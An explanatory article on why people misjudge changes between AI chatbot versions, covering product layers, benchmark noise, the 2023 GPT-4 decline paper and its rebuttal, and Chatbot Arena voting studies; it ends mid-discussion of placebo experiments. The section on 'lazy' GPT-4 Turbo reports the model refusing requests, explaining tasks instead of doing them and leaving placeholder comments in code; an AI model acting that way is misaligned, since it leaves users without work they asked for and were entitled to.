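# Why people overstate or understate the differences between AI product versions

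## What changes between versions of an AI product, and how people judge it

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are commercial products built around a large language model. This is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. Companies replace these models often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and its *Changelog* for developers list five numbered releases between GPT-5.3 in February 2026 and GPT-6.2 in November. People regularly claim that a new version is a leap or a disappointment, or that the company has secretly made the product worse. Many of these claims don't match test results. Working out how far they are off requires knowing what can change in such a product and what people are judging when they call one version better than another.

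### The layers under one product name

An AI model is a set of weights, billions of numbers fixed during training. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, handles a request. When the user presses enter, the program sends the message together with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and any files in use. The server splits this text into tokens (short pieces, each with its own number) and runs them through the weights to get a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the whole computation, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 passes. Nothing the user types changes the weights. If the same question gets a different sort of answer this month than last, the company may have replaced the weights or changed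 another part of the product. The difference can also be due to chance, since the server usually picks at random among the likelier tokens.

The part of the product closest to the weights is the serving software that runs them. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, changes to this software's request routing, safety filters or method of picking tokens occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour while the weights stay the same. The differences can also be larger, as when OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026, with a bug in image encoding that degraded the models' understanding of pictures. OpenAI fixed the bug three days later and advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations, since it may have affected the results of any image tests run before the fix.

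The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company puts before the user's messages. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI changed the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant, then ChatGPT's quick-answering model, to make it more conversational, but kept the same version number.

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers. In Claude Code, as Hallie explains, it also controls how many files the model reads and how thoroughly it checks its work. OpenAI changed this setting on January 10, 2026, when it shortened the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking because users seemed to prefer faster answers. It accidentally lowered the Extended setting as well, and restored it on February 4. A subscriber who complained between those dates that Extended had become less thorough was right. Effort can also change when a customer switches models, because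 Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Claude Fable 5.2 to high. A developer who moves from Opus to Fable by replacing only the model's name therefore raises the effort by one level, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that the change "shows up only as different cost, latency, and results".

The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and memory and decides when a task is finished. Researchers disagree about how much it matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming work, in one harness and 55.4% in another. Papers often present gains of two to four points as meaningful advances between models. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) pooled many benchmarks and found that scores varied over a range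 5.2 times as wide across models as across harnesses. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of sorting scattered information, no harness changed scores by more than a point on average, while the models' averages spanned 27.2 points. These findings are compatible because averages can hide large differences for particular pairings of model and harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) made twelve comparisons between harnesses running the same model on a large set of tasks, and in eight of them the scores were within 5 points of each other. Yet on a small, hard set, one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did 14 points better in one harness than in another. So the model usually matters more, but for a particular model on a particular test, the harness can make as much difference as a new version would.

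Finally, two people who disagree about "ChatGPT" may have used different models, even on the same day. A router may choose the model for each request. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them based on the type of conversation, its likely difficulty, the tools it needs and what the user asks for. Even when users choose for themselves, one label can cover several models. Someone who selects GPT-6 in ChatGPT gets GPT-6 Sol at most thinking levels and GPT-6 Astra at the level called Pro, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Free users get GPT-5.6 Luna. Subscribers on the $200 plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro switch automatically to GPT-5.6.

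### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is a version of a model that its maker says will not change. An alias is a name that can point to different models over time. Developers who use the models through a programming interface (an API) can often choose between the two. For example, Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot, and the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest snapshot of that version. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, however, undated names are also snapshots, so the format of a name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. Anthropic calls it a common misconception that these undated names point to whatever is newest.

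Google makes a weaker promise about its stable Gemini models, saying that they "usually don't change". It replaces the model behind each "latest" name with every release, after giving two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI's chat-latest alias follows the model that paying users get in ChatGPT. OpenAI updated the model behind that alias on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026.

Most people never see any of these names because they use an app, which works like an alias. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* announced more direct answers and tighter formatting for a model that kept the name GPT-5.6 Sol.

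### Capability, behaviour, perceived quality and public claims

People who argue over whether a version is "better" may be talking about any of four things. Capability is what a model can do on a defined task when set up well. Behaviour is what the model does by default, including its tone, length, formatting and tendency to refuse. Perceived quality is how good a person thinks the answers are. A public claim is what a company, user or commentator tells an audience about a version.

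Suppose a new version of a model solves 78 of 100 programming problems, up from 70, but explains each solution in two curt sentences instead of a page. The model has become more capable, but a student who relied on the explanations would rightly find it worse for their purposes. If the student then posts that the company has made the model stupid, the claim is false, even though the disappointment is sincere and has a cause.

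The change of manner in this example is ordinary. Anthropic told developers to adapt their prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.5 because of its "more concise, direct communication style". With Claude Opus 5, the confusion appeared in the launch material. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, default answers are longer than on Opus 4.8, but a customer quoted in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* found the responses "clearer and more concise". The customer may well have been right about answers in its own product, with its own prompts, but readers who took the remark to describe the model's defaults got the direction of the change wrong.

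How good a model seems depends on the user as well as on its answers, and it can seem worse because users' standards have risen, a possibility that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines. Users can also notice problems that tests miss. OpenAI wrote of its GPT-5.3 Instant update that problems of tone, relevance and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks". A benchmark score is therefore good evidence on whether a model can still solve equations, but hardly any evidence on whether it has become unpleasant to talk to.

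People overstate a difference between versions when they claim a larger one than the best available measurement supports, and understate it when they claim a smaller one. A better test may later change which claims count as overstated or understated. The difference may also have no single true size. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small, freely downloadable models across six updates, using questions on general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Average accuracy rose with every update, by 4 to 29 percentage points, but the new versions also failed some questions that the old ones had answered correctly. Sheng and Lu call these failures negative flips. For example, when asked to pick the loudest animal on Earth from a list of answers, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, and its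 successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

Such flips were not rare. For five of the updates, Sheng and Lu looked at short programming problems that the old version had solved. There were between 121 and 296 of these per update, and the new version failed on between 17 and 40. They set every model to output the most likely token at each step, so random sampling cannot explain the flips. Large commercial models may flip more or less often. Still, a user whose work resembles the flipped problems would get worse results from a version that is better overall, so a statement such as "the new version is 9 points better" means little unless the tasks are specified.

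### Why true anecdotes mislead

*Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Reddit user who compared working with GPT to throwing something into the trash from far away, because sometimes it goes in and sometimes it doesn't.

Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of the tasks that people bring to it, and that nothing about it changes. Each user tries five tasks. Three failures can fall among five tasks in 10 different ways, four failures in 5 ways and five failures in only one, so the chance of three or more is

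10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 = 0.0579

or about 5.8%. Among a million users that makes roughly 58,000 people for whom the model failed on most of what they tried. (A million is a small crowd in this business. OpenAI puts ChatGPT's users at 1 billion a week.) Every one of the 58,000 could describe the experience truthfully.

The calculation treats all users as alike, but real users differ. If the model succeeds on 90% of tasks for half of them and on 70% for the other half, the overall rate is still 80%, but the share of users with three or more failures rises to 8.6%.

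What forum readers see depends on who posts. Suppose one in ten of the 58,000 users who had a bad run posts about it, and one in a thousand of the other users posts anything. These rates are invented, but it seems safe to assume that frustrated users are more likely to post. The forum then receives about 5,800 posts from people who had a bad run and about 940 from everyone else, so about 86% of the posts come from a group that makes up 5.8% of users. Their posts are sincere and detailed, and they support one another, but they describe a decline that did not happen.

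Reading more of the posts would not show whether the model had declined. If the success rate had really fallen from 80% to 70%, about 163,000 users in a million would have had three or more failures, nearly three times the 58,000 expected at 80%, but their posts would have read much the same. Only the number of posts would differ, and interpreting that number requires knowing how many people used the model, how readily they post, and how many complaints arrive in a week when nothing is wrong. Forums don't provide this information, so a suspected decline calls for a test on fixed tasks.

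Research based on forum posts has the same limit. Li and colleagues analysed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, and found that on average 61.3% of the problems users reported concerned whether the chatbot worked correctly and reliably. They collected top-ranking posts, so Reddit's ranking had already filtered the sample. The figure is good evidence of what people complain about, but it doesn't measure how often the chatbots fail, because it leaves out users with nothing to report.

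*InfoOrgBench* includes three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra with identical settings. The average scores differed by at most 0.4 points, but the score on an individual task changed by 5.9 points on average from one run to the next. A person who tries one task before and after an update may therefore see a difference that the update did not cause.

Luck also produces false praise. With the same model, which succeeds on 80% of tasks, 0.8⁵ or about 33% of users succeed on all five of their first tasks, and some of them will say the new version is much better. On average, they will succeed on four of their next five tasks. About two thirds of this group, some 220,000 people in a million, will see at least one failure in those five. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An unusually good or bad first result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, because the luck that helped produce it does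 not carry over. A user who does not allow for this may conclude that the company launched a brilliant model and then quietly weakened it.

Regression to the mean also makes new versions look better than they are, because people are most likely to try one just after the old one has let them down. If a version succeeds on 80% of tasks, users who happen to see three or more failures in five tasks will have had an average success rate of only 38%. If those users then switch to a "new version" that is the old one under another name, their average success rate will rise to 80%.

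Users who had a bad start are the most likely to leave. Those who stay would see the model seem to improve, but there are too few of them to balance the complaints of users who started with good luck. If all 58,000 users with a bad start leave after their first five tasks, the remaining users as a group see their success rate fall from 82.6% on those tasks to 80% afterward, even though the model hasn't changed.

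## ChatGPT in 2023: a change in behaviour reported as a loss of ability

By the summer of 2023, many heavy users of ChatGPT believed that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had become worse since its release in March. Some thought OpenAI had weakened it to save computing costs, which the company denied. On July 18, three researchers at Stanford and Berkeley posted a paper that seemed to prove the users right. The paper's scores have no bearing on current models, but people still mistake a change in a model's habits for a loss of ability, as many of the paper's readers did.

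### The drop from 98% to 2%

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. They sent the same questions to each snapshot through the API, left the system prompt at its default and kept randomness low. This was far better than collecting anecdotes, because neither luck nor users' rising standards could explain a large difference.

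In one task, the researchers asked the models whether a number such as 17077 was prime and told them to think step by step before answering yes or no. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Another task used 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that runs submitted programs against tests. The share of GPT-4's answers that passed without any edits fell from 52% to 10%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 22% to 2%.

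The next day, the headline of a news story by Confino (2023) presented the result as a collapse in ChatGPT's ability to solve a simple math problem, from 98% to 2%. It did not mention that GPT-3.5 had improved by 79 points on the same questions. This improvement should have made readers suspicious, since it would be odd for one model to get much worse at arithmetic while another from the same company got much better in the same three months.

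### The reply by Narayanan and Kapoor

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, replied that month with *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* in their newsletter, now called Normal Tech. Before turning to the data, they explained how companies make chatbots. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months for the largest models, so companies don't repeat it for an existing model. Fine-tuning, a cheaper stage that comes afterward, shapes how the model responds to users, and companies redo it regularly. This suggests that a model's behaviour will change a good deal between snapshots and its capabilities will change little. But fine-tuning can also suppress a capability, so the argument makes a real loss less likely without ruling it out.

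All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that answered "prime" every time would score 100%. If the test also included 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the same model would score 50%, no better than chance. If an update switched its fixed answer to "composite", its score on the primes would fall from 100% to 0%, but its score on the balanced test would stay at 50%. A model that answers "prime" with probability p, whatever the number, also scores 50% on the balanced test on average, because it scores p on the primes and 1 − p on the composites. A shift from mostly answering "prime" to mostly answering "composite" would produce a fall like GPT-4's from 97.6% to 2.4%, even if neither snapshot could test whether a number was prime.

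Narayanan and Kapoor gave the models 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at telling primes from composites. Even the March version of GPT-4 mostly only appeared to reason. Asked about 19997, it listed the 33 primes from 3 to 139 as possible factors and then said that none of them divided the number, without doing any of the divisions.

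The coding score fell for a simpler reason. The June version put formatting marks around its programs, the kind that make a chat window display text as code. Chen and colleagues submitted each answer to LeetCode unedited, and the marks made the programs invalid. They did not check whether the code between the marks was correct.

### What the revised test found

Chen and colleagues then revised the paper, citing the reply. They added 500 composite numbers to the 500 primes, resubmitted the programs with the extra text removed, and added new tasks. The *Harvard Data Science Review* had published the paper by March 2024 (Price, 2024).

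| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 primes (first version) | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| 500 primes and 500 composites (revised) | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Code, submitted as written | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Code, extra text removed (revised) | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

The correction reversed GPT-4's result on code. The March version solved 26 of the 50 problems, and the June version solved 35. With so few problems, luck could explain some of that gap, but there is no sign of a decline.

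On primes, GPT-4's fall shrank from 95 points to 33. (The revised paper is not quite consistent here, as one of its tables gives 49.6% for GPT-4 in June and 56.8% for GPT-3.5 in March.) GPT-4's March score of 84% is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that every snapshot was hopeless, because the two groups used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. Of these 16,907 numbers, 11,401 (67%) are even or end in 5. A model that looked only at the last digit, called those numbers composite and called everything else prime would get all the primes and 67% of the composites right, for a total of 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, which left only about the hardest 5% of composites, where this shortcut is useless. The match with GPT-4's score may be a coincidence, but because the shortcut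 scores just as well, 84% is not evidence that the March version could do more than spot easy composites.

The June version no longer did even that, apparently because it had stopped writing out its steps. Its answers on this task averaged 3.9 characters, down from 638 in March. At the time, a model that skipped the written steps usually did no other reasoning before it answered.

Chen and colleagues added a second mathematical task that gives better evidence that the missing steps were the cause. They asked GPT-4 how many "happy numbers" lay in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, which gives 1 + 0 = 1. The answer is a count, so a switch from yes to no cannot explain a change in the score. GPT-4's score fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June when it was asked to work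 step by step, but rose from 27.0% to 32.0% when it was asked only for the answer. Only the March version complied with the request to work step by step.

Format could also make the newer version look much better than it was. Chen and colleagues connected the models to a program that searched Wikipedia to answer questions, and GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In at least some cases, the older version, from March, had found the correct answer but had not put it in the format the program required.

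Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that the paper contained no evidence of lost capability is therefore well supported for code. It is a little less secure for primes, because the June version scored about 50% whether or not the researchers asked for steps. In a talk that October, *Is ChatGPT is getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) held that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same capability. That is plausible, but only a test with such prompts could establish it.

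### What survived the reply

The claim that GPT-4 had lost its ability was an overstatement, but it would also have been wrong to say that nothing had changed. A company's software that copied GPT-4's reply straight into a program could have stopped working in June, even though the code inside the reply had improved. The prompt had asked for "the code only", so the user would have had every right to complain. The share of opinion-poll questions that GPT-4 answered also fell from 97.6% to 22.1%, which would have ruined a study that relied on those answers.

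Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that frustrated users whose prompts no longer bring out a capability take little comfort in knowing that it still exists. Developers could keep using an old snapshot, but in 2023 OpenAI withdrew each one after a few months. Willison (2023), a programmer, doubted that GPT-4 had declined and suspected that the novelty had worn off, but he still thought that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here".

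OpenAI conceded in a July 20 update to a blog post that, although most metrics had improved, "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". Scientific American quoted the update in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The paper supports about that much. Its title refers to behaviour, and Zaharia satisfied Narayanan and Kapoor that he and his co-authors were not alleging deliberate degradation.

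### "Lazy" GPT-4 and the winter break hypothesis

A new round of complaints began in November 2023. *Has ChatGPT really gotten 'lazy'?* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that entrepreneurs and technology executives found OpenAI's best models refusing some requests or explaining how to do a task instead of doing it. Programmers complained that GPT-4 left gaps in its code, with comments marking what they had to fill in.

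On December 8, OpenAI acknowledged feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier". It wrote that it had not updated the model since November 11, that the change was not intentional and that it was looking into a fix. Many readers took this to mean that the model had changed on its own. OpenAI then clarified, in a statement quoted by The Daily Beast, that it had not meant this. It explained that differences between versions could be subtle, and that customers and staff might take a long time to notice if only some prompts gave worse results. The November update could therefore have caused the December complaints, and the lack of later updates did not prove that users were imagining the change.

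Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* also provides some independent evidence. It describes a test in which the makers of Aider, a programming tool, gave models 89 tasks that involved moving code around in large files. GPT-4 Turbo, released in November, left "lazy" comments in place of code on 12 of them. It scored 20% overall, while the June version of GPT-4 scored 26%, even though 28% of the tasks were too long for the June version to read. Aider had chosen the tasks to provoke laziness, so 12 in 89 does not represent the rate in ordinary use. On Aider's older set of 133 smaller exercises, GPT-4 Turbo was typically lazy on only two or three.

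As in July, the results depended heavily on the instructions. When Aider asked for changes in a different format that programmers commonly use to list edits, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose to 61% and the June version's to 59%. GPT-4 Turbo left lazy comments on 4 tasks, down from 12. Users had been sharing other remedies, such as telling the model that they had no hands or would tip it $2,000. Aider tried a prompt of this kind, and the scores got worse.

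The most popular explanation was that GPT-4 may have learned from its training text that people write less and postpone projects in December, and was imitating them. ChatGPT's system prompt included the date. The developer Rob Lynch reported a test of this idea in a December 11 post, which Willison (2023) quoted. Lynch gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task many times, with a system prompt that set the date in either May or December, and collected 477 answers for each month. The May answers averaged 4,298 characters and the December answers 4,086. According to Lynch's statistical test, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in four million tries.

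The AI researcher Ian Arawjo tried to reproduce the result with a sample of 240 and could not, Science Times (2023) reported. His sample was probably large enough to be informative. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of about 630 characters in answer length. If Arawjo's answers varied as much, an experiment with 240 answers per month would detect a real gap of 212 characters about 95% of the time. If 240 was the total for both months, it would still do so nearly 75% of the time. So the effect either did not exist, was smaller than Lynch's result suggested or depended on details of Lynch's set-up.

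Even if Lynch was right, the hypothesis would not explain much. A 5% shorter answer may contain the same program with fewer comments, which is hardly a refusal to do the work. The complaints also started in November, before the system prompt could have included a December date.

Later research makes it less surprising that a date could affect a model at all. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only the date in the system prompts of six small, freely downloadable models. When they compared two dates from 2024 to 2026, the answers to a median of 6.6% of test questions switched between right and wrong, but the switches largely cancelled out, and the score typically moved by only about two points. No date in that period significantly lowered any model's accuracy. They did not test GPT-4, but their results suggest how a date could change many answers without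 making a model worse in winter.

The evidence confirmed that GPT-4 Turbo sometimes left work unfinished, but not that the time of year was the cause. In January 2024, OpenAI announced a new GPT-4 Turbo snapshot "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". CDOTrends' *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Turbo Update Fixes Laziness Problem* noted that the company did not say what had gone wrong or what it had changed. In February, according to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 "should now be much less lazy". Aider also ran a laziness test on the new snapshot, and according to a post on the forum of Cursor, a code editor, the snapshot was lazier than the model it replaced.

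## Judgements that changed while the model stayed the same

GPT-4's behaviour changed during 2023, which made it hard to test Willison's suspicion that the novelty had worn off. Users make the same complaints whether the product has got worse or they have become more demanding. To tell these causes apart, researchers need models that stay fixed and people who judge them repeatedly without knowing which models they are judging. A public website had been collecting such judgements since spring 2023.

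### More than a million blind votes

Chatbot Arena, which the research organisation LMSYS ran at the time, lets anyone compare models for free. A visitor types a request, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation and then votes for Model A, Model B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

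Pressing "both are bad" means that neither answer was good enough, whichever was better. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, by Zihan Chen, Lei Nico Zheng and Di Zhu, describes this choice with a threshold. If the two answers seem to the voter to have qualities a and b, and the voter accepts nothing below a standard r, the voter rejects both when

max(a, b) < r

and otherwise prefers the better one. Suppose the answers seem worth 6 and 4 out of 10. A voter with a standard of 5 picks the first. If that voter's standard later rises to 7, the same two answers get "both are bad", even though the voter would still prefer the first if forced to choose.

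Even when two models stay the same, their share of "both are bad" votes can rise because people's standards rise, people notice more flaws, or the answers get worse, for instance when people ask harder questions. Chen, Zheng and Zhu call a voter pickier in either of the first two cases, which researchers cannot tell apart using the votes alone.

They took LMSYS's published log of votes and kept the 1,260,967 votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, in which both models were fixed, either as dated snapshots or as models with published weights. They left out 23 aliases. They compared votes on each of the 2,231 pairs only with other votes on the same pair, so better models arriving on the site could not directly affect the result.

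Within the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, going from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. One of those pairs compared Claude 2.0 with the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, the version whose answers about prime numbers had caused alarm.

The direction of this change is more certain than its speed. Half of the votes are on pairs that people judged for about two months or less, so the figure of 1.71 points a month comes from many short, overlapping trends. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated a separate level for each month, the share was 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023, or about 1.2 points a month. Among the few pairs that people judged over at least six months, the trend was 1.1 points a month. The change was probably between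 one and two points a month.

Meanwhile, the models on the site had improved a lot. A typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical model from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes did not fall. Across all votes on the site, including those on new models, it was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

### Harsher verdicts, same preferences

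During 2024, voters rejected both answers more often, but when they picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often as before. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points according to the fitted trend. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed at about 66.5%, with a trend of 0.00 points a month and a margin of error of about two points over the whole period. That share should have fallen if voters had become careless or if one model in each pair had secretly got worse.

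The study's evidence is weaker for 2023, the year of the GPT-4 complaints, than for the year that followed. Only 8% of all the votes come from 2023. The stronger model's share fell during the first months of the data, at one point to 9.4 points below its May level, and recovered only partly. This fall may mean little, because those months contain few votes on a small set of early models.

Votes could also have become harsher because the voters changed, with enthusiasts coming first and sceptics later. Chen, Zheng and Zhu followed 24,508 voters who returned over at least a month, and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month within the same voter. Newcomers also became harsher. On the same pair of models, a first-time voter in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers than one in May 2023. A change in who visits the site could explain the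 harsher newcomers, but not the change in returning voters.

The log identifies voters only by a code derived from their network address. A household, an office or a university can share an address, so some of these returning voters were several people. If large shared networks were responsible for the trend, removing the busiest addresses should have weakened it. Removing the busiest 1% changed it only from 1.90 to 1.83.

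### Could the questions, the models or the website have changed?

Chen, Zheng and Zhu repeated the analysis on many subsets of the votes. The trend was positive every time.

| Votes compared, always within the same pair | Change in "both are bad" per month |
|---|---|
| All votes | +1.71 points |
| Easy, single-question requests in English | +1.30 |
| Prompts that recurred often | +1.61 (margin of error includes zero) |
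| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots only | +1.41 |
| Models with published weights only | +2.12 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | +1.16 |
| Only within periods when the voting page did not change | +1.03 |

A change in the questions people asked is the hardest of these explanations to rule out. The log contains no text, but it records each prompt's language, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven labels for features such as complexity. LMSYS had a language model assign these labels using the same criteria throughout. Adjusting for all of this lowers the trend only to 1.63. On easy requests in English, where users' growing ambition should matter least, about three quarters of the trend remains.

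Even so, the recorded features of prompts and conversations explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair. Chen, Zheng and Zhu calculated how much hidden differences would have to matter to remove the trend. If these shifted over time in the same way as the recorded ones, the two together would have to explain 23% of the variation, about twelve times as much as the recorded ones do alone. They consider this reassuring, but it is only moderately so, because the exact question surely has a large effect on whether two models both fail. The steady ranking doesn't rule out hidden differences either, since harder questions could make both models in a pair do worse without changing their order.

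Something besides the voters' standards may also have been changing. Only 8 of the 40 models checked passed a strict test for stable answer length. Llama 3 70B's answers grew by 5.9% a month, even after allowing for the length of the request. Its weights were public and fixed, so either people were asking for different things or somebody had changed the settings. Still, the trend among the stable models was smaller but clear, and changes in settings could explain it only if they affected OpenAI's, Anthropic's and freely downloadable models in the same direction.

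Changes to the website are a less likely cause. LMSYS altered the code of the voting page 56 times, 11 of them substantially. After the substantial changes, the share of "both are bad" votes shifted no more on average than it did at comparison dates, and the only two statistically significant shifts were decreases. Traffic and the share of "both are bad" votes rose sharply in the final week of the data, but the trend is still 1.56 without that week.

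People probably did become harder to satisfy, though more ambitious questions may account for part of the rise. Either change could lead someone to complain sincerely that a model had got worse when it had stayed the same. A person who asked for a limerick in 2023 and a working program in 2024, for example, would see the same model fail more often.

### Where the standard comes from

In expectation-confirmation theory, which Richard Oliver proposed in 1980 and other researchers later applied to software, satisfaction depends on how a product performs compared with what the user expected. A person might therefore be disappointed after an exciting launch. Studies of software in this tradition usually measure expectations about the product itself and how these change with use. But if expectations came only from the product, satisfaction with an unchanged model should eventually settle, because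 people would learn what to expect from it.

According to adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in a 1964 book, people judge a thing against a standard formed from all their experience with things of that kind. A better model from one company therefore makes another company's unchanged model seem worse. Newcomers to the Arena could arrive with high standards because they had already used recent models elsewhere. This theory is compatible with one based on expectations, since what a person expects of ChatGPT may come partly from using Claude.

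If a reader's reference level is an average over long experience, one strong answer should barely change it. Someone who has read 200 answers with an average quality of 6 and then reads one worth 9 has a new average of 6.015. Chen, Zheng and Zhu could test whether one strong answer had a larger effect, because the site chose which models each voter saw. They found that voters who had just seen a stronger model were no harsher in their next vote.

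The data do not record which other AI products each voter had used. The average strength of the models on the Arena rose almost linearly, so its effect cannot be separated from that of anything else that grew steadily over those months. The releases of new top models do not clarify the effect either, because on unchanged pairs, "both are bad" votes fell by 1.3 points when a new GPT-4 Turbo appeared in April 2024, but rose by 5.0 points when GPT-4o appeared that May.

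A drift of one to two points a month is less than half a point a week. It could produce steady complaints about every model that stays on the market, but it could not by itself cause a wave of complaints within a few days. The data end in August 2024, so it is not known whether standards have kept rising at this pace. The voters were also people who chose to spend time comparing chatbots, and they may not be typical of other users.

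### Two labels on one model

Unlike voters on the Arena, users of a product usually know which model they are judging, and the name alone may affect what they think of the answers. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) asked 365 people in the United Kingdom to use a chatbot to plan a week's holiday for two on a budget of £2,000. Participants first chose between two versions of a fictional model, one rated five stars out of five for performance and the other three, without being told that both were GPT-4o mini.

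When people saw only the stars, just 9 of 192 chose the weaker, three-star version over the five-star one. The other 173 participants, selected at random, also saw an energy label like those on European refrigerators, with a poor F for the five-star version and a good B for the three-star one. Of these, 68 chose the three-star version.

The two groups used the chatbot in much the same way, with a median of about four prompts each, but rated it differently. On a seven-point scale, median satisfaction was 5.33 among those who had chosen three stars and 6.00 among those who had chosen five. For perceived quality, which covered accuracy and reliability, the medians were 5.00 and 5.33. Klesel and Messer's test statistics imply that a randomly picked five-star user was more satisfied than a randomly picked three-star user about 63% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected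 if the groups did not differ.

Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, but the participants chose their own labels. The energy label had the most influence on people who cared about the environment, so the three-star users probably differed from the others before they used the model. They may have been more critical of AI, or of products in general. To reduce this problem, Klesel and Messer compared only people who had seen the energy label, but people in that group still chose freely.

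Because the energy labels were assigned at random, comparing everyone who saw them with everyone who did not avoids the problem, but the test is weak. The labels raised the share of three-star users by about 35 percentage points. If using the three-star version lowers satisfaction by two thirds of a point, the group that saw the labels should be about a quarter of a point less satisfied overall. An experiment with 365 people could easily miss a difference that small, and the poor energy rating might also have made the five-star users feel guilty. Assigning the stars at random would be a simpler test. The current result fits the idea that a label changes how good an answer seems, but does not establish it.

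### Whether belief changes performance

In other experiments, researchers randomly assigned people descriptions of a fake AI that supposedly helped them with a task. These experiments also test whether believing the description affects people's work or only their opinion of it.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave all participants the same scrambled words to solve. They told one group that it would get no help, a second that the system would adjust the difficulty based on their mistakes, and a third that an AI would adjust it by reading their stress from a webcam. The second group expected to do better than the group without help, and afterwards believed that they had. They solved 71.1% of the puzzles, compared with 70.6% for the group without help. The webcam story did not significantly raise expectations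 in this experiment.

In a second experiment, 75 people each solved one round of 40 puzzles with the pretend webcam AI and one without. They expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with it and 21.1 without, but they solved about 24.5 and 24.3, so they had underestimated what they could do alone. After finishing, they still rated their performance higher with the AI.

Kosch and colleagues nonetheless suspected that belief could affect performance, because the people who expected the largest gains from the AI also tended to show the largest gains. Practice could also explain that pattern. Participants forecast their performance just before each round, so anyone who got better with practice would have expected more and achieved more in the second round, whichever round had the AI.

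Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, 2023) did find that people performed slightly better when they thought an AI was active. They attached electrodes to the fingers of 64 people and told them that an AI would use the readings to adjust the pace of a task. In each of 400 trials, a letter flashed on the screen for a twentieth of a second, and the participant had to say which of two letters it was. The fake AI was marked as active in half the trials. Participants averaged 604 milliseconds and 90.07% accuracy when they thought it was active, and 611 milliseconds and 89.35% when they did not.

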